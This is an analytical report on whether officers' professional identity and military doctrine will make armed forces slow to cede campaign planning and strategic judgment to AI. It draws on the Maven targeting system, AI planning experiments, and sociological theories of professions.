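# Military professional identity as a brake on ceding strategic judgment to machines

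## What officers decide, and what AI now does in headquarters

Armed forces fill their highest posts from within. A general who commands a campaign has usually spent about thirty years in uniform and was promoted at each step largely for showing, or seeming to promise, good judgment when information was poor and lives were at stake. Officers' professional identity, their shared sense of what makes them good at their work and worthy of rank, rests heavily on that judgment. Since 2017 the US military has been bringing AI into its headquarters, first to find targets and more recently to help draft plans. If such software comes to plan campaigns better than officers do, it will compete with them at the skill for which they were promoted. Does that make armed forces slow to hand over strategic judgment, and does the slowness last once a rival seems to win by moving faster?

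Strategic judgment means deciding what a war or campaign should achieve, by what plan and at what risk. Most of what AI does in headquarters today is other work.

### One campaign at three levels

Military writers divide war into three levels, and the 1991 war over Kuwait illustrates all three. At the strategic level, political leaders and their senior military advisers decide what a war is for. President George H. W. Bush decided that American forces would drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but would not go on to Baghdad. At the operational level, between national strategy and single battles, commanders plan campaigns. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, turned Bush's aim into a plan for more than five weeks of bombing, then a ground attack in which Marines and Arab forces held the Iraqis' attention at the Kuwaiti border while two army corps swung through the desert to the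 west. The tactical level is the fighting itself. On 26 February, Captain H. R. McMaster's cavalry troop, with nine tanks, ran into a much larger Iraqi armoured force in a sandstorm and attacked at once.

Schwarzkopf had help with his plan. A commander's staff does most of the work before the decision. Under American joint doctrine (the planning rules common to all the services), this work begins with mission analysis, which *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first step in which the staff produces its own judgments. The staff reads the order from above, the intelligence and the list of available forces. It then works out the stated and implied tasks, the limits that apply, the assumptions it must make, what the commander still needs to know and what could go wrong. A written brief takes a planning team a week or more. After that, the staff drafts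 courses of action, which are rival outline plans. In the essay *Leadership*, Huitt (2025), a US Army lieutenant colonel, describes the usual division of labour, in which the intelligence officer works out what the enemy may do, the operations officer drafts the options and the leader selects one.

The word "selects" understates the commander's role, which can include rejecting the plan on offer and asking for different means. In the autumn of 1990, Schwarzkopf's planners, working with the one army corps they had, drew up an attack more or less straight into the Iraqi defences. Schwarzkopf thought the plan was not good enough and told Washington that he would need a second corps to go around the defences, which Bush sent.

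An American officer typically starts as a second lieutenant in charge of a few dozen soldiers. Boards of more senior officers read reports by each officer's superiors and decide whom to promote. Those who do well attend a staff college, where mid-career and senior officers learn planning and high command, and go on to command a battalion, then a brigade. The president nominates generals and the Senate confirms them. Almost nobody joins at a senior rank from outside the military, and no army hires a corps commander from industry. The decision about how far to trust a planning machine will therefore fall to officers whom this system selected for planning without one.

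### A ladder of reliance

Officers can lean on software to very different degrees. Suppose that Schwarzkopf's headquarters had had today's AI.

1. The software sorts information. It marks Iraqi tanks in satellite images, so that analysts need not search every frame.
2. It forecasts. It estimates how much of Iraq's Republican Guard will survive two more weeks of bombing.
3. It proposes plans. It drafts five outlines, and one of them is the sweep through the western desert.
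4. It recommends one plan. It ranks the five and puts the sweep first.
5. The headquarters follows it by default. The sweep goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, and nobody really looks for one.

On the first four rungs, the software is a decision-support system, which gives a commander information, forecasts or recommended actions that the commander may accept or reject. On the fifth rung, officers cede judgment through deference, which means following a machine's recommendation without an independent judgment that could lead them to reject it.

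The fourth and fifth rungs are hard to tell apart from outside. Under nominal control, a human formally decides but almost always approves what the machine proposes. A careful commander with a very good machine would also approve nearly everything, so a count of approvals alone cannot show whether officers have deferred. One also has to know whether anyone formed a judgment that could have differed from the machine's proposal.

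AI can shape a commander's decisions even on the lower rungs. A commander who picks from five machine-drafted plans is unlikely to think of a sixth, and in 1990 the solution was a plan outside the initial options, using forces that nobody had yet sent. This is still only influence, because the commander can reject all five plans.

### Maven, and the twenty people who matched two thousand

The main American system in the field is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target.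 A user selects it and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result. Large language models, the first of which was Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English. A former technical head of Maven says the models also help analysts read the enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

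Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. It had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. NATO bought it for its supreme headquarters in Europe in 2025. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, links their hesitation to fears of dependence on an American company, a concern separate from how officers see themselves.

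Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeat an often-cited comparison about Maven. With the system and twenty people, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly performed comparably to the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which needed over two thousand support staff. They also report that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Their source is Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps and its contractors developed the system.

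Probasco does make the staffing comparison, but it describes exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops fired at practice targets. She gives no footnote for it and does not say which measure of performance the corps matched. The two numbers may also count different things, because the twenty people made up the cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" two thousand staff members. It is also unclear whether the twenty include the company engineers whom Probasco's team saw working beside the soldiers. The passage compares only headcounts, so it does not support the claim of a hundredfold saving in time. That claim may have started as one about staff, since two thousand divided by twenty is a hundred, but this is a guess. A large saving in labour still seems likely, though repetition has made the exact ratio seem more certain than it is.

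More important, those twenty people did targeting work, which begins after somebody has decided what the campaign is for. A targeting cell asks which trucks are missile launchers and what can reach them in time. It does not ask whether destroying launchers will bring the enemy to terms, or whether the war should go on. How high officers are on the ladder is separate from how large a decision they are making. Maven's ranking of weapons for a strike is already at the fourth rung, but the decision is a small one.

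The phrase "course of action" blurs this distinction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was talking about a strike when he said in March 2026 that users of Maven now go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" in one system. Staff officers also use the phrase for the outline of a whole campaign, so readers who see it in a press release may need to check which is meant.

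### Trials of machine-made plans

In the second of the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in 2025, AI tools produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Breaking Defense (2025), though not all of the plans would have worked. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That is far more than any staff can read, so a headquarters that wanted to use them would also need software to narrow the list, which would push it from the third rung towards the fourth.

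Advocates now quote the results of the third experiment, held in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a report for the Air Force, says the best tool took under a minute and 97 percent of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The colonel in charge qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the briefing data for the tool beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical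 human performance, and the problems were tactical, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship.

Military staffs have used AI for campaign planning, but there is little measurement of how well it works. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with three AI tools. Staff checked the output, and an official quoted in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) called the method "AI generated, human curated". This was third-rung use on a real campaign document, but nobody published a test of the output's quality. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams with AI finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good. It names neither the study nor the organisation behind it, so the claim is weak evidence.

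An October 2026 study by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is the closest public test of operational judgment. They gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Another model graded the responses against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. The best model met 62 percent of them. The main group of models met requirements 58 percent of the time when the answer was in a single document and 33 percent of the time when it had to be inferred. The models did worst at working out what the commander would still need to know. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weak points and separately called for publishing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold.

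No officers wrote briefs for comparison, so the 62 percent figure is not evidence that AI does worse than officers. Four trained planners who graded a sample also agreed with one another only moderately. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military. In three of four pairs of models from the same maker, the more capable model scored higher, so the figure may rise as models improve. None of these trials compared an AI's campaign plan with one by experienced officers, so the idea that AI will plan campaigns better than they do is still a supposition, though a plausible one.

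### Two errors and three answers

People go wrong with machine advice in opposite directions. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as accurate as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the case of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988: on their account the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, and the crew, under extreme stress, put their own wrong judgment in its place. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, saw something like it in a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team built on an AI-drafted plan, found half an hour in that it lacked the resources to carry the plan out, and heard one member object: "The machine said it was okay." (They call their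 evidence anecdotal.)

Neither term covers an army that defers to AI because a rival does, or is believed to, and seems to gain by it. This report calls that "competitive deference", and an army can practice it without being mistaken about the machine.

There are three views of what officers will do. The first is that their reluctance to cede judgment to machines holds, and they keep choosing plans themselves whatever rivals do. The second is that this reluctance collapses after a rival's success, and competitive deference takes over. The third is that it survives in form, while officers in practice approve what the machine proposes. Official statements are not enough to distinguish the first from the third. Major General John Cogbill, who commands the US Army's 11th Airborne Division, said in May 2026 that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility", according to DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026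 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*. An officer could say this whether he weighed every plan or approved whatever the machine proposed.

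## Why a profession defends its right to judge

Sociologists offer a better reason to expect officers to hold on to strategic judgment than General Cogbill's assurance that AI cannot replace command responsibility, which was easy to give. For decades they have studied how doctors, lawyers and other experts win control of a kind of work and keep outsiders from doing it. They call a profession's recognised right to do such work, and to decide who else may do it, its jurisdiction. If planning campaigns is the officers' jurisdiction, they will probably defend it against planning software, much as doctors have defended prescribing against pharmacists.

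### What Huntington and Janowitz thought officers were for

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of the military profession in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In his view a profession has expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is "the management of violence", which means organising, planning and directing a force. Flying a bomber in that force, however well, is a different skill. Responsibility means that officers answer for the military security of society, their client. Corporateness means that officers think of themselves as one body, apart from laymen, with its own standards for entry and promotion.

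Planning mattered a great deal in Huntington's account. He graded officers' competence by the size and complexity of the force they could direct, and ranked highest those who could run a large combined land, sea and air operation. Software that planned such operations better than officers do would hurt the standing of generals but barely change that of lieutenants. Generals also have the most say over whether to adopt it.

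Earlier technology tended to raise the value of officers. Huntington wrote in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963) that the new weapons since 1945 had made the management of violence "increasingly skilled, complex, and difficult". Jets and missiles gave officers more to coordinate. Planning software might do some of that coordinating, so the older pattern is a poor guide to how it will affect officers' value.

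In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz contrasted heroic leaders, who embody fighting spirit and personal courage, with military managers, who organise people and machines by rational calculation. He thought that armed forces needed both, and that managers were gaining ground as war became more technical. A machine that drafts campaign plans does the manager's work, but it takes little from the heroic leader, whom soldiers admire for going forward under fire. Managers therefore have more reason to resist such a machine, yet they are also the officers most likely to welcome a better tool for calculation. If machines took over planning, officers could also base more of their pride on courage and leading from the front again, which would make the loss easier to bear.

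Both books are old, but officers still think in their terms. In her foreword to *Rethinking Military Professionalism for the Changing Armed Forces* (Hachey, Libel and Dean, 2020), the sociologist Meredith Kleykamp writes that Huntington's book remains the model military professionals use to understand their expertise. She suspects that the model fits less well now that armies work alongside contractors in war and need cyber specialists from outside the military.

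### Abbott's theory, with a machine-drafted plan

Huntington asked which features make an occupation a profession, while Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), asked who does which work and who is trying to take it from them. He argued that professions form a system because one profession's gain is often another's loss.

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. General Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon in 1950 shows what these mean in a campaign. North Korea's army had driven the Americans and South Koreans into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. MacArthur's diagnosis was that the enemy had overstretched itself and depended on supply lines through Seoul. His treatment was a landing far behind the front, at Inchon, near Seoul. In between came the inference. Would the enemy collapse if he cut those lines? Could he spare the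 troops, and could ships get in on tides of some thirty feet? The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts, but the landing worked. (That autumn MacArthur judged that China would not intervene in force, and he was badly wrong.)

Abbott considers inference, the reasoning from diagnosis to treatment, the most purely professional part of the work, because a client needs an expert most when no rule leads from one to the other. If this reasoning becomes routine, assistants or machines can do the work and outsiders can claim it, but if it is so obscure that nobody can follow it, clients begin to doubt that the profession knows anything. Campaign planning is closer to the obscure extreme. A doctor who is unsure between two illnesses can often try a drug and see what happens, while a commander usually gets one attempt and must think through the enemy's responses beforehand. The result also depends a good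 deal on luck and the enemy's mistakes, so it is hard for anyone, including officers, to prove who plans well.

Software that drafts a campaign plan covers parts of all this work. It sorts the situation into a type of problem, produces a course of action and writes it out as a draft order. Inference seems to be its weak point for now, judging by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' mission-analysis test. Better models would weaken the officers' claim, and speed may too, because a plan that appears within a minute makes the inference look routine, even if it was difficult and the software got it wrong.

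A profession has to assert its right to judge before the public, in law and in the workplace. Abbott observed that the public's picture of a profession takes decades to change and the law is also slow, but people in a workplace can rearrange who does what within a few years. The boundaries between professions blur most where there is too much work. In an overworked hospital, nurses end up making decisions that officially belong to doctors.

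Suppose an army adopts planning software on these terms. The public still sees a general announce the campaign, and the commander is still legally responsible for it. In the workplace, a major in a planning cell at two in the morning, with a draft due at six, either reworks the software's plan or just tidies the wording and sends it up. The major could stop reworking plans altogether while the public and legal claims stayed the same, which would leave officers with only nominal control even if nobody intended it.

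### Which settlement leaves the plan with officers

When two groups claim the same work, they eventually reach what Abbott called a settlement. Software has no interests of its own to press, so the officers' rivals here are the companies and data specialists who build and run it. Lacquement (2003), in *Army Professional Expertise and Jurisdictions*, an attempt to apply Abbott to the US Army, lists five settlements. For campaign planning they would look roughly like this:

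| Settlement | Who would do what | Where strategic judgment would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Officers draft and choose the plan, and they alone decide whether to use software | With officers |
| Subordination | Specialists run the software under a commander's direction; officers set the task and check the result | With officers, if they could do the work themselves |
| Division of labour | Officers set the aims and lead the troops; the specialists' software supplies the plan | Officers keep the aims and lose the plan |
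| Intellectual control | Officers write the doctrine that defines a good plan; others apply it with software | With officers in doctrine, with others in each war |
| Advice | Specialists offer a machine-made plan; officers formally decide | With officers, if they can assess the advice |

Full control looks unlikely for the US military, which already relies on a private company for Maven. Subordination is the settlement that would let officers use the software and still exercise their own judgment, but it depends on competence as well as rank. A surgeon can direct an assistant because the surgeon knows what the assistant is doing and could take over. Similarly, a commander would need planners who could still produce a rival plan without the software, or at least find flaws in the software's plan.

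Someone who takes advice keeps the formal right to decide but may be unable to judge the advice. Patients, for example, have every right to refuse an operation their surgeon recommends, but they hardly ever do because they have no means to judge the recommendation. A commander whose staff had forgotten how to plan unaided would be in much the same position. Abbott thought that advisory arrangements were often a stage in a longer contest, in which the adviser was either on the way to taking over the work or had recently lost it.

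Professions win and lose such contests largely through abstraction. A profession with abstract knowledge can redescribe a problem so that it falls within its own field, as doctors did when they called heavy drinking a disease. The makers of planning software can describe a campaign as a problem of prediction and optimisation, in which a general's experience is one more source of data. Robert McNamara's civilian analysts made a comparable claim against the generals in the 1960s. Officers can reply, as much military doctrine does, that command is an art and that a machine-made plan is only raw material. This reply may work, but Abbott warned that a profession can make its knowledge too abstract to defend. If generals say only that war is an art, a defence minister has no way to tell good generals from bad ones.

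Abbott's study of the American clergy shows how a profession can lose its work to others even while its members keep their posts. In the nineteenth century, people often took low spirits and family troubles to a minister. Neurologists and later psychiatrists redefined these troubles as medical. The clergy had no comparable theory and ended up learning counselling from the newcomers. Something similar could happen to officers if they came to assess plans only by the measures the software calculates, such as predicted losses or the probability of success.

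### What an army would defend

James Burk, a sociologist who applied Abbott's ideas to the military in a 2002 essay, treated legitimacy as a separate condition alongside expertise and jurisdiction. To be legitimate, a profession's form of knowledge has to match what society currently considers good knowledge. AI could therefore weaken officers' legitimacy even if they remained just as good at planning, because voters and ministers might come to trust statistical prediction more than long military experience.

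Lacquement, then an army lieutenant colonel teaching at the Naval War College, wanted the Army to decide which work was worth defending. He would have stopped commissioning new officers directly into the support branches, and he urged the Army to explain better why it should avoid tasks such as disaster relief. So a profession may give up work on purpose to protect its core, and what it gives up depends heavily on how it defines that core. Lacquement restated Huntington's definition as the leadership of soldiers in the organised use of coercive force, and he wanted officers to be experts first in people: leadership, morale and physical capacity. An officer who accepted that might let software write the plan and feel that the profession had lost nothing essential. Lacquement would probably have objected, since he also counted the conduct of land operations as core expertise and held that the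 Army could not delegate its responsibility for land warfare.

The Australian Army has used this vocabulary in the debate about AI. Its chief, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, says the profession rests on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, published by the army's research centre, uses his framework and argues that AI differs from aircraft or nuclear weapons because it encourages people to delegate steps in a decision. The paper argues that a commander who approves a recommended strike without understanding the reasons for it does not have meaningful control. It says the profession should set its own limits on AI before policymakers do, and warns that officers who rely on AI's answers may lose the skill to judge them.

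The article's most useful example comes from the artillery. Australian gunners let a computer work out the firing data, then check the result by hand against maps and safety traces before they fire, so the computer stays subordinate to them. This would be harder to copy in a campaign headquarters, because firing data have a right answer that soldiers can quickly work out another way, while checking a campaign plan takes a second planning team, which may need weeks. The article is mainly about what officers ought to do, so it is weak evidence of what they will do when time is short.

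Officers have unusual means of defending their work. They run their own schools, write their own doctrine and choose their own successors. If doctors could hold off rivals for a century from a weaker position, one might expect generals to do at least as well.

### An employer that gives orders

The comparison with doctors assumes that officers are free to defend their work. A surgeon who dislikes one hospital's software can look for a job at another, but a colonel has only one possible employer in his own country, and that employer can order him to use the software. Lacquement accepted that civilian leaders have the final say over the Army's jurisdictions, although generals may argue their case. Most officers in a democracy would say they ought to obey such a decision, and Huntington's idea of responsibility to society requires it. An officer's professional identity therefore includes a duty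 of obedience that can override the defence of the profession.

Andrew Bacevich, then an army captain teaching history at West Point, made a harsher argument in his 1979 essay *Progressivism, Professionalism, and Reform*. He argued that professionals need personal autonomy and that the US Army had been taking it away for 75 years. He traced this to Elihu Root, the secretary of war whose reforms after the Spanish-American War usually get the credit for making the Army professional. Bacevich thought they had made it a bureaucracy that controlled officers by making them compete for good reports, school places and promotions, and forced out those who failed to move up. By this account, if promotion boards began to favour officers who used planning software, few ambitious majors would refuse to use it for long. The pressure Bacevich described is plausible, but he offered no data to show how strong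 it is.

In *Will Army 2025 be a Military Profession?* (2015), Don Snider, a political scientist at the Army War College who had served three combat tours in Vietnam, described the US Army as both a profession and a bureaucracy, with bureaucracy as its default. Professionals apply expert knowledge using their own judgment, while bureaucrats follow procedures under close supervision. Snider thought the professional side was only slightly ahead in 2015. In an Army survey, junior officers' and sergeants' satisfaction with their freedom of action fell below 67 percent, the level the Army considered acceptable. One successful battalion commander told Snider, in effect, that he would not risk a top performance report on the initiative of an inexperienced platoon leader.

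The survey and the commander had nothing to do with AI, and the complaint was more about peacetime training than war. Still, such a commander would probably approve a machine's plan, because if it failed he would have followed the procedure, whereas if he overrode it and failed he would have to explain himself. Requiring a human to approve every plan would not change this much, because people in a bureaucracy can satisfy the requirement just by signing.

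The objection does not defeat the case for resistance. In the same survey, between 70 and 78 percent of Army leaders were rated effective at mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. That is a lot of autonomy for a bureaucracy. The generals at the top of the hierarchy also belong to the profession, and they write many of the rules on how headquarters use software. Obedience to civilian leaders rules out open refusal much more firmly than it rules out quiet resistance. A government can order a staff to use a planning tool, but it cannot easily check whether the staff takes the results seriously, so officers who dislike the tool may comply and then ignore it.

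The state also has no other supply of commanders, though it has found other suppliers for much else. Kleykamp notes that more civilian contractors than American troops were dying in Afghanistan, and that universities and companies probably know at least as much about cyber-defence as the military does. Snider warns that professions can die, and he names railway schedulers among those that have disappeared. His warning bears on planners in particular, because the schedulers' expertise was working out in advance what should move where and when.

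An army's leaders can also change what counts as professional. Valerie Fournier, who studies organisations, has described how managers use the language of professionalism to instil the behaviour they want. The Australian article already calls for officers who combine technical fluency with traditional judgment. If promotion boards rewarded technical fluency, which is easier to observe, officers could come to take pride in working well with machines, and their professional identity would then speed the adoption of those machines.

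## Command as an art in military doctrine

Western military doctrine describes command as an art that officers learn through experience. A promotion board that rewarded officers for working well with planning software would go against much of what armies teach them about command. Officers who believe this doctrine have a reason to resist planning machines that is unrelated to protecting their careers or jurisdiction. They may think that a machine would judge badly, or that it would be wrong to let one decide.

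### Clausewitz and the general's glance

The idea of command as an art goes back largely to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, he uses the word "friction" for what separates real war from war on paper. He illustrates it with a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey easily by nightfall. But the traveller finds no fresh horses, the road is bad and hilly, night falls, and he is glad to get any bed at all. In war, such things happen everywhere at once. Fog delays a report to the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

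Clausewitz thought that nobody could learn about friction from theory, and compared the theorist to a swimming master who teaches the strokes on dry land. A language model, which has learned about war from text, looks like an extreme case of learning without experience. But many peacetime officers have never seen a campaign either, and armies still let them plan campaigns.

Clausewitz wrote that three-quarters of what a commander must reckon with is uncertain, and that new reports often add to the doubt. He therefore thought a general needs both coup d'oeil and resolution. Coup d'oeil, French for "glance", is the ability to see quickly a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. Resolution is the courage to act on that glance and answer for the result. He noticed that some officers who are resolute in a junior post become less so when promoted, because they now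 see the dangers of a wrong decision.

Clausewitz supports the view of command as an art less firmly than his reputation suggests. He wrote that art begins where judgment begins and preferred "art of war" to "science of war", but he denied that war is really either, because a painter or an engineer does not work against a living opponent who reacts. He thought business competition was a closer comparison. Holmes, a scholar at Swansea University, argues that commentators have made too much of chaos in *On War* and too little of planning. On his reading, a good plan predicts the enemy's responses and allows for them, and the general's genius lies above all in carrying the plan out. If Holmes is right, Clausewitz might have seen some use for planning software. Clausewitz also agreed with Napoleon that many of a general's problems would be worthy of Newton or Euler. He took this as a reason to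 rely on intuition, but a computer may be able to quickly solve problems that would take even Newton too long.

### How mission command came out of Prussia

Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Over the following decades, Prussian reformers looked for a way to command large armies spread over long distances. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He gave his commanders an objective and only the most essential orders, and left the tactical details to them. The Germans called this *Auftragstaktik* and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. Mission command is its English-language descendant. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces this history, though it dates Jena to 1809, and quotes an American regulation of 1905: "An order should not trespass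 on the province of the subordinate."

Mission command gives officers at every rank a claim to judgment of their own, but much of the case for it rests on the limits of the people at the top. The Army's reasoning is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in battle, or could keep up with the number of them. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in a European defence journal, relates the view that Prussian generals adopted the method mainly because nineteenth-century technology had made armies too fast and too dispersed to direct from the centre. Newer technology could reverse that. A general who can see every company on a screen may be tempted to command every company. (The article itself is more hopeful, and holds that AI could strengthen subordinates in armies that already trust them.)

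Giving a machine an aim and leaving it to work out the plan looks much like mission command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as robots become more autonomous, people should move from controlling them to commanding them. They asked whether machines could meet the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. For several principles, they answered "Yes and No". The US Army's version requires subordinates to answer to their commander for how they use the authority they receive, a condition that software plainly fails. Even so, a habit of delegating could make officers more willing to hand planning to a machine.

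### Where the manuals put judgment

The U.S. Army calls command "more art than science" because it depends on intangibles that require judgment. It considers control, which means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent, more science than art because control deals with what a staff can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and what a shell does when it lands. The Army's *Mission Command* (2012) used "art of command" and "science of control" as formal terms. The 2019 edition dropped the definitions but kept the distinction, and added that machines and calculations cannot precisely control war.

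The Marine Corps makes a similar distinction between science and art. A Marine Corps University summary of its doctrine treats ballistics as science and the intuitive ability to assess a situation and decide what to do as art. The Marine Corps Association's *The MCDPs*, a guide to the Corps's main manuals, describes planning as science when it involves analysis and as art when it calls for synthesis, judgment and creativity. The Corps still lists *MCDP 6* (1996), on command and control, and *MCDP 1* (1997), on warfighting, as current. It meant its command doctrine to be independent of any particular technology, which helps to explain why the doctrine has lasted. Marines therefore still learn about judgment from texts written before software could draft a plan.

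Australia separates command from control differently. Its 2024 doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, gives command five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other units do. Most of the elements of command concern a commander's standing rather than skill, so better software would not change them. The American distinction is more vulnerable, because the line between art and science can move. Gunners once relied heavily on a practised eye to place their shells, and now a computer does the calculation. If software came to do the same for synthesis, an army that had defended command as an art would have to explain why a person should still do that part of it.

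### Testing the argument

Put as premises, the doctrinal case against handing strategic judgment to machines runs roughly like this:

1. War is uncertain, and the enemy adapts.
2. Data from past wars therefore predict the next one poorly.
3. Good decisions in war also need values and responsibility.
4. Only a person can supply values and responsibility.

Hardly anyone disputes that war is uncertain, but this favours human commanders only if they cope with uncertainty better than machines do. Generals also make mistakes under uncertainty, as when MacArthur misjudged China within weeks of his success at Inchon. Clausewitz said that one should judge genius by average results, since anybody can be right once.

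A stronger argument for human command is that enemies adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. Something like this happened in the board game Go in 2023, when an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that no strong human player would have had. But another computer program had found the weakness for him. This is a good reason not to trust one machine unsupervised, but it gives little support for trusting unaided officers, because an enemy's software can study their habits too.

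In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) give the most ambitious defence of the claim about data. They argue that war demands abduction, which looks for an explanation of puzzling facts, and that machine learning performs only induction, which generalises from past cases. On their view, more data or computing power will not help. The German attack in the Ardennes in December 1944 shows the difference between the two. The Germans had kept their preparations off the radio, and Allied staffs, used to learning of German plans from intercepted messages, mostly took the quiet as reassuring. Good abduction would have meant looking for other explanations. Oscar Koch, General Patton's intelligence officer, did suspect an attack, but most of his colleagues did not, so people find abduction hard too.

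If Hunter and Bowen are right, no machine of the present kind will ever plan a campaign well. But they were writing about narrow machine learning and regarded general AI as science fiction. Current language models can write out several explanations of a set of reports and compare them. Philosophers may dispute whether this is real abduction, but a general would mostly care whether the explanation was correct. Language models did poorly at inference in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test, but they seem to be weak at it rather than incapable of it.

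Values are harder to get from data. A president cannot learn from records of past wars how many lives Kuwait is worth. The link between responsibility and good decisions is less obvious. A commander who is accountable for deaths may think harder about the plan, or may become timid, as Clausewitz saw in newly promoted officers.

The remaining claim is that only a person can supply values and responsibility. People can state many of their values in advance, such as limits on civilian casualties, and software can apply them. On responsibility, the article on AI and military decision-making notes that a court can punish a commander but not a robot. This is a sound reason to keep a person in charge, but a general who signs a plan without reading it is just as liable for it. The person also doesn't have to be an officer, since a civilian could in principle choose among machine-drafted plans.

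### When prediction gets cheap

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where an enemy brigade is or what it will do next. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that easier prediction creates more occasions for judgment, much as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. They add that good data also become more valuable, and that war may leave armies short of both good data and judgment.

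Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Judgment difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

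They concede that machines can take over where people can specify their judgment precisely in advance. A doctor adds little if a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, but has to decide afresh for each patient with diabetes or depression. They think war mostly requires fresh decisions too. Even so, their table puts planning among the tasks that people share with machines.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's definitions should comfort officers less than their conclusion does. They match prediction with "orient", the step in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in which a commander makes sense of a situation. The article on AI and military decision-making places coup d'oeil, the quick recognition of a situation, in the same step and considers it evident that AI can help with it. By these definitions, the gift that officers most admire in great commanders is largely prediction,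 which is becoming easier to obtain. Deciding how much outcomes are worth becomes more valuable, but in a democracy the largest of those decisions belong to elected leaders. Officers would keep many others, such as how much risk to accept with their own troops to spare civilians.

Software that plans and reasons may take over some of those judgments too. If Schwarzkopf had asked such a system for a plan to free Kuwait with few American casualties, it would have had to weigh another week of bombing, which might save soldiers' lives, against the danger that the coalition would break up in the meantime. The draft plan would have arrived with that judgment about what outcomes are worth already made. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the system's values came from people, and that somebody must still decide whether they suit this war. That reply is convincing for the aims of a war, but less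 so for the hundreds of small trade-offs inside a plan, which no commander will review one by one.

They also leave open who will have time to judge. They expect even junior soldiers to need political sense and technical skill, because AI will bring many more decisions. If those decisions come faster than people can consider them, staffs may approve the machine's proposals without reading them, however valuable their own judgment would have been.

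### Three claims that doctrine runs together

When officers say that command is human, they may mean that machines cannot judge well, that machines are not allowed to decide, or that officers should not lose the skill of commanding. The first chapter of the U.S. Army's manual makes claims close to all three. It states that machines cannot precisely control war, that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, and that units must practise mission command in barracks and in training if they want to rely on it in battle.

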